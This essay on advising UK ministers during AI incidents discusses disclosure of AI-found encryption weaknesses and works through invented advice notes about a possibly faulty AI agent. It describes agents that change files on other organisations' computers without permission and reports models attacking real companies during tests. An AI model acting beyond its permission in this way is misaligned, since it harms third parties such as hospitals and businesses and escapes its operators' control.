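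In July 2026 publication was fairly easy. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep data private, in forms that did not threaten any system in use. Outsiders could check some of the work. A post on a cryptography blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that a complete attack is very easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A method that only speeds up an attack is harder to check, and may need expert review even when it comes with a computer-checked proof.

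The weaknesses announced on 5 December affect cryptography in use. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. After consulting the US government closely on what to disclose and when, they withheld their methods and did not name any algorithm. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

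The statement came at the end of a confusing week. On Monday 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the new standards. On Wednesday the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, urged the operators of those networks to move to the new standards faster because of discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. It did not say whether these included Anthropic's attack. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and that cryptocurrencies plunged as investors tried to make sense of it.

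British officials cleared up part of the confusion before the companies did. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed at a briefing on Thursday that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in use, and was separate from Monday's research. He would not name the algorithms. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that Burnham's office agreed with the American assessment and saw no imminent danger.

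Withholding the method was surely right, because organisations will need years to replace the affected systems. But the NSA could have said on Wednesday, without helping attackers much, that its warning was unrelated to Monday's paper. It could also have explained why people should hurry if there was no immediate threat. A danger several years away is urgent if the repair takes several years, but few people will work that out from two separate announcements.

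Whitehouse's reassurance was better than the ones about beef, because he gave some reasons. He said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, and that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, have brought forward the change to their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, but the NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the country's highest-priority systems. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as how long a hospital takes to replace old equipment, but without knowing them a hospital manager cannot tell which date to take seriously.

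The public also has to trust the people making the claim. The companies benefit if their models look powerful and their conduct looks responsible. The NCSC's confirmation helps, but the agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. It should say whether it checked the mathematics itself or passed on its partner's judgement, because its confirmation would be more convincing if it had done the check itself.

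If the weakness allows a complete attack, an outsider could create a key and challenge the companies to break it. Breaking it would prove the claim without revealing the method, but would also identify the weak algorithm. A safer alternative is to let a few independent cryptographers examine the work in confidence and publish their verdict.

### What to publish when the evidence is secret

Even when the evidence has to stay secret, the government can publish the question ministers asked, the advisers' confidence, the options and a date for saying more. On 3 December it might have issued a notice like this invented one:

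"Ministers asked the NCSC whether a new weakness in encryption means that Britain should bring forward its 2030 deadline. The NCSC checked the weakness independently and has high confidence that it is real. It has moderate confidence that criminals could not exploit it within a year. The weakness is unrelated to the research published on Monday. Ministers considered bringing the deadline forward for everyone, or only for banks and hospitals. They have kept it for now because a rushed change could interrupt services. We are withholding the method and the names of the algorithms because attackers could use them. By 1 June 2027 we will publish them or explain why we still cannot."

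This would tell an attacker little beyond what Whitehouse said in public. A bank could use it to plan, and an MP could ask why ministers had not treated hospitals differently. Sometimes the options will be sensitive too. If ministers are considering whether to disconnect a network at midnight, for example, they should publish the list of options the next morning.

The date matters because advice tends to stay secret after the reason for secrecy has passed. Under the UK Government's code, advisory committees should set realistic deadlines when they delay publication, and record why they have not published final advice. SAGE and AISI are not formally among these committees, but both could follow the same rules.

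Someone also has to decide what to withhold. The Cabinet Office made that decision for SAGE in 2020 and is now responsible for AISI too, so one department could receive the advice, help ministers act on it and then choose how much the public sees. McLean would be a better choice, with the NCSC able to object in writing on security grounds. But she reports to the Cabinet Secretary, so she is not fully independent either. The Intelligence and Security Committee should therefore receive the unpublished part at the same time, so that someone outside government can judge whether it needed to be secret.

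## A worked advice note for an AI incident

Suppose the fault in the AI agent comes to light on a Tuesday. By 6pm AISI has logs from three customers whose agents tampered with other organisations' computers, and COBR wants advice. As before, suspending the agent now would cost £200 million and prevent 80% of the £5 billion of damage that a real fault would otherwise cause. Both notes below are invented, but they follow the layout of real briefing papers.

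### A bad note

> *Invented example*
>
> To: the Secretary of State
>
> **Unsafe AI agent**
>
> Testing has shown that the agent is unsafe. Experts agree that it could cause catastrophic damage to hospitals and businesses. We looked at other options, but none was viable. The evidence requires suspension, and we need your agreement tonight.

Most ministers would agree to this within a minute, and nearly every phrase in it would mislead them.

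| Wording | Fault | What the minister would wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| "is unsafe" | Gives no probability, and includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable | The fault is real, when it probably isn't |
| "Experts agree" | Hides estimates that run from 2% to 15% | No serious person would object |
| "could cause catastrophic damage" | Gives no amount, likelihood or date | Disaster is likely, perhaps tonight |
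| "none was viable" | Names no option and gives no reason | Somebody has worked out what waiting for a test would do |
| "what the evidence requires" | Presents a political decision as a finding, and leaves out the £200 million | There is nothing to decide, and the scientists will answer for the result |
| "tonight" | Gives no reason for the deadline | Somebody knows how fast the damage is spreading |

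The official who wrote this may still have recommended the right thing, because suspending the agent is the cheapest choice on these figures if the damage is spreading fast. Even then, the minister who agreed to it would have been right by luck.

A good note can be short and make a recommendation. Officials usually ask ministers for decisions in a paper called a submission, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) released its template for one after a freedom of information request. DWP's *Freedom of Information request 248/2011* (2011) puts the issue, the recommendation and the timing on a single page, with at most 100 words for the issue. Officials also had to explain any very urgent deadline, give their reasons for discounting options and include doing nothing as an option where appropriate, and the bad note would have failed all three requirements.

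Under the UK Government's standards for intelligence analysts, a judgement should contain a hypothesis, a probability and a timeframe, so that events could prove it wrong. A judgement of "unsafe" would also fail these standards, because nothing that happened on Wednesday could disprove it.

### A better note

Government scientists have been both brief and honest about weak evidence. The UK Health Security Agency's *Risk assessment for SARS-CoV-2 variant* (2021), dated 3 December, covers the new Omicron variant of Covid-19 on one page. The agency rated the threat to vaccine protection red, the worst of three colours. Its confidence was low because it was reasoning from the virus's mutations and had no data on how well vaccines were working. It gave no colour for the severity of infection and wrote "insufficient data" instead.

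UKHSA has also given two confidence levels in one sentence. In *Influenza A(H5N1) 2.3.4.4b B3.13* (2024), the agency placed a bird flu outbreak in American cattle at level 3 on its scale with high confidence, and added with low confidence that the outbreak might have reached level 4. Advisers on AI could do the same, since they will often be sure what an AI agent did long before they know why.

The note is best kept to one page and written by the experts themselves, so that nobody else needs to shorten it and their range is less likely to be cut. The Institute for Government's *Making decisions in government* quotes David Davis, a former Cabinet minister, complaining that papers reached him beneath a two-page summary, a one-page summary and a handwritten summary by his private secretary.

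> *Invented example*
>
> **Advice to COBR on the AI agent. Version 1, Tuesday 18:00. Cleared by the directors of AISI.**
>
> **Question.** You asked how likely it is that the agent is faulty, and what would follow if you suspended it now, waited for a test or did nothing.
>
> **What we know.** Agents at three customers have changed files on other organisations' computers without permission. We have read the logs ourselves and have high confidence in this. The company tells us that no other customer is affected, but we have not seen its records.
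>
> **Chance of a fault.** Our central estimate is 8%. The nine of us gave estimates from 2% to 15%. Our confidence is low, because we have logs from only three customers and have had one afternoon to read them.
>
> **Minority view.** Two of us say 2%. All three customers had switched off the same safety setting, which could explain the behaviour without any fault in the agent.
>
> **Options.** A faulty agent could destroy records at about 60 hospitals and 4,000 businesses over the next month. The Treasury values this damage at £5 billion. The savings below are averages, compared with doing nothing.
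>
> - **Suspend now:** saves £120 million. This would avert 80% of the damage, but would cost £200 million whether or not there is a fault. The company has agreed to act within an hour of a written request.
> - **Test for 48 hours, then suspend if we find a fault:** saves £184 million if the damage spreads slowly, or £64 million if it spreads fast. We do not yet know how fast it spreads.
> - **Do nothing:** saves £0.
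>
> We have not costed a suspension that lasts only as long as the test. The Treasury will do so by 22:00.
>
> **What would change this advice.** If we saw the same behaviour at a customer that had left the safety setting on, we would raise our estimate to about 30%. The company's network records, which we expect tonight, should show how fast the agent reaches new computers.
>
> **Next version.** We will update this note at 22:00, or sooner if a fourth customer reports the same behaviour.

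This note has no boxes or tables because a minister on the way to COBR will probably read it on a phone. DWP took the boxes out of its own template so that people could read submissions on a BlackBerry.

The 8% estimate is the hardest part of the note to write. After its own incident in July, AISI published careful counts but wrote that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. That was right for a public report, but a minister who has to decide that evening needs even a poor estimate, because without one they will make up their own.

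Counts can't simply replace the estimate. In July agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, which is also 8%. But nine of those runs involved one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI had run only 43 times, so that model misbehaved in about one in five of its runs. Neither figure is the chance that a particular agent has a fault.

A suspicious minister might object to the list of options. The Institute for Government's *Handling submissions as a special adviser* quotes George Eustice, a former environment secretary, warning against papers with three options, two of which make no sense. Doing nothing is close to being such an option here, because the free test is always better. It still belongs in the note as a baseline, and the advisers label it as one.

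The company's agreement to act may be the most important item in the note. When asked in January what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a dangerous model, Narayan replied that the government believed in regulating AI at the point of use, and pointed to laws for particular sectors. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Until Parliament passes a clause like this, a minister may only be able to ask a company to act.

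The note should also state who would lose access to the agent. In a Lords exchange in June, recorded by Westminster Brief, a peer said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw two models from everyone who was not a US citizen. The minister confirmed in reply that the models were by then unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. If a British request had a similar effect, the cost could be well above £200 million, depending on whether ministers count losses abroad.

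### Why the speed of spread decides at 8%

The savings in the note come from the earlier calculation at 8%. In that calculation, a suspension on Thursday would still avert 50% of the damage if it spread slowly, but only 20% if it spread fast. Waiting is £64 million better than suspending now in the slow case and £56 million worse in the fast one.

The two choices are equal if a suspension on Thursday would still avert 34% of the damage. AISI therefore only needs to find out whether the share is above or below about a third, without measuring the speed precisely. It might be able to do that in an evening from the network records.

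The experts' disagreement matters too, as the savings at each end of their range show.

| Chance of a fault | Suspend now | Wait, slow spread | Wait, fast spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −£120m | £46m | £16m |
| 8% | £120m | £184m | £64m |
| 15% | £400m | £345m | £120m |

At 2% ministers should wait and at 15% they should suspend, whatever the speed. The speed affects the choice only between about 6% and 12%, and the central estimate is in the middle of that range. The note should include the minority view because, if the two experts at 2% are right, ministers can choose without the network records.

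All of this assumes that the test gives a clear answer, but real investigations are often slower. On 23 October, about 12 weeks after its July incident, AISI published its explanation of why the incident had happened. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real companies during tests, apparently because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic (2026) corrected this explanation in a fuller assessment, which concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have made such strong claims so early. Anthropic had also found a fourth incident that it had missed in its first search.

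If the test on the agent gives no clear answer, ministers will face the same 8% chance on Thursday, with less damage left to avert. Even in the slow case, suspending then would avert an expected £200 million of damage and cost £200 million, so it would save nothing overall. Waiting is therefore worth £184 million multiplied by the chance of a clear answer, and it beats suspending now only if that chance is above about 65%. The minister should ask the engineers to estimate the chance of a clear answer, and version 2 of the note should include their estimate.

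### Which numbers ministers may change

Ministers may change the two figures that contain a value judgement: the £5 billion, which includes a price for each hospital's lost records, and the £200 million, which depends on whose losses count. In the slow case, a minister who values the harm at more than about £7.7 billion should suspend the agent now.

Ministers may not change the 8%, the range, the number of hospitals at risk, or the shares of 80%, 50% and 20%. They can question all of these, ask to see the working and get a second team to check it. If a minister still doesn't believe the estimate, the record should show the advisers' figure and the minister's reason for departing from it.

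If a minister persuades AISI to write 16% instead of 8%, a hospital manager or an allied government that reads the note will think the agent is twice as likely to be faulty as the experts believe. Changing the figure can be tempting because it leads the minister to suspend the agent, but the minister would reach the same decision by keeping the 8% and counting the harm double.

### The minister's decision

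At half past six the minister still does not know how fast the damage would spread. If the two speeds are equally likely, waiting saves £124 million on average and suspending now saves £120 million, so the figures barely favour either. The minister has to choose on other grounds, and writes this invented record at the foot of the note:

> "I have decided to ask the company to suspend the agent tonight. AISI puts the chance of a fault at 8%, with low confidence, and I accept that the agent is probably sound. I would rather impose a cost of £200 million that may prove unnecessary than risk the records of hospitals that never chose to use it. I will reconsider at 22:00, and I will answer to Parliament for this decision even if the test finds no fault."

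Another minister could reasonably have waited, and could also have taken responsibility for that decision in four sentences. The Institute for Government warns ministers that putting off a decision is rarely wise, but waiting for a test is a decision if the record states the reason for waiting and when the wait will end.

The minister should see at once what has changed in version 2. Under the UK government's guidance for SAGE, new information in each scientific situation report usually appears in red. Intelligence analysts have to state how a judgement differs from their last one. The UK Health Security Agency reissued its Omicron page after five days, when it had British data. It now rated the variant's growth advantage red with high confidence, but still had too little data to judge severity. Version 2 of the invented note might begin, "Changed since 18:00: the damage is spreading slowly.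 Our estimate is still 8%."

### A checklist for a real note

A private secretary could put these questions to any note about an AI incident before it reaches the minister.

1. Does it answer the question that ministers asked?
2. Can you tell what the advisers saw for themselves from what the company told them?
3. Is there a number for how likely the danger is, with a range?
4. Is there a separate rating of the evidence, with a reason for it?
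5. Would the experts who disagree recognise their own view?
6. Could a sensible person choose each option, apart from a labelled baseline, and do the advisers give the cost of doing nothing?
7. Do words such as "unsafe", "viable" or "requires" make the decision for the minister?
8. Which figures contain a value judgement, and can the minister change it?
9. What would change the advice, and when is the next version due?
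10. Who cleared it, and did someone other than the author check the figures?
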